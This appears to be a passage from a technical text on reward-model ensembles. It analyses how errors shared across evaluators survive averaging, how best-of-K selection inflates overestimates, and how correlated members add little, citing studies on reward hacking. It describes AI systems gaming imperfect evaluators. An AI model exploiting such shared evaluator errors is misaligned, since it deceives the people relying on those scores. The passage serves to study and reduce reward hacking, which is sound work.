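Shared errors are a more serious problem. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each member's error into a part common to all members and a part of its own. As with the bias of a deep ensemble, averaging leaves the common part untouched and disagreement does not reveal it. Suppose an ensemble has five members, and the total variance of each member's error is 1 for two kinds of response:

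| | Mostly shared errors | Only individual errors |
|---|---|---|
| Shared variance | 0.9 | 0 |
| Individual variance | 0.1 | 1 |
| Error variance of the mean | 0.92 | 0.2 |
| Expected disagreement | 0.08 | 0.8 |

A rule that penalises disagreement would most affect the second kind, for which the mean is far more reliable. The danger increases with the number of candidates searched. If the errors have bell-curve tails and a developer picks the best of K candidates, the expected overestimate is at most √(2v ln K), where v is the error variance of the mean, apart from a constant that affects all candidates equally. With 100 candidates, this limit is 2.9 for the first kind and 1.4 for the second.

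Adding members helps little if their errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, five members are equivalent to 1.67 independent ones, and fifty are equivalent to only 1.96.

The members' scores alone can't reveal the part of the error that all the members share. If every member overrates a response by 1, the scores are the same as if the response were better by 1. An evaluator therefore needs an outside measure of quality, such as human ratings. If that measure is noisy, its noise looks like an error that all the members share. Afrin and Shihab remove this effect by measuring the members' errors against two independent references and taking the covariance, which works for the same reason as multiplying the errors from two labels.

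Earlier experiments fit this account. Hahami and colleagues cite work by Coste and others in 2024 in which penalising disagreement reduced reward hacking, and work by Eisenstein and others in which taking the minimum could do worse than taking the mean when the ensemble was small or its members were correlated. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which reward-model ensembles were no better than random selection at choosing training comparisons, and their uncertainty was only weakly related to their errors. A developer deciding between the mean and a penalty should therefore test both with the same ensemble members and number of candidates, and have people or an automatic checker rate the responses each rule selects.
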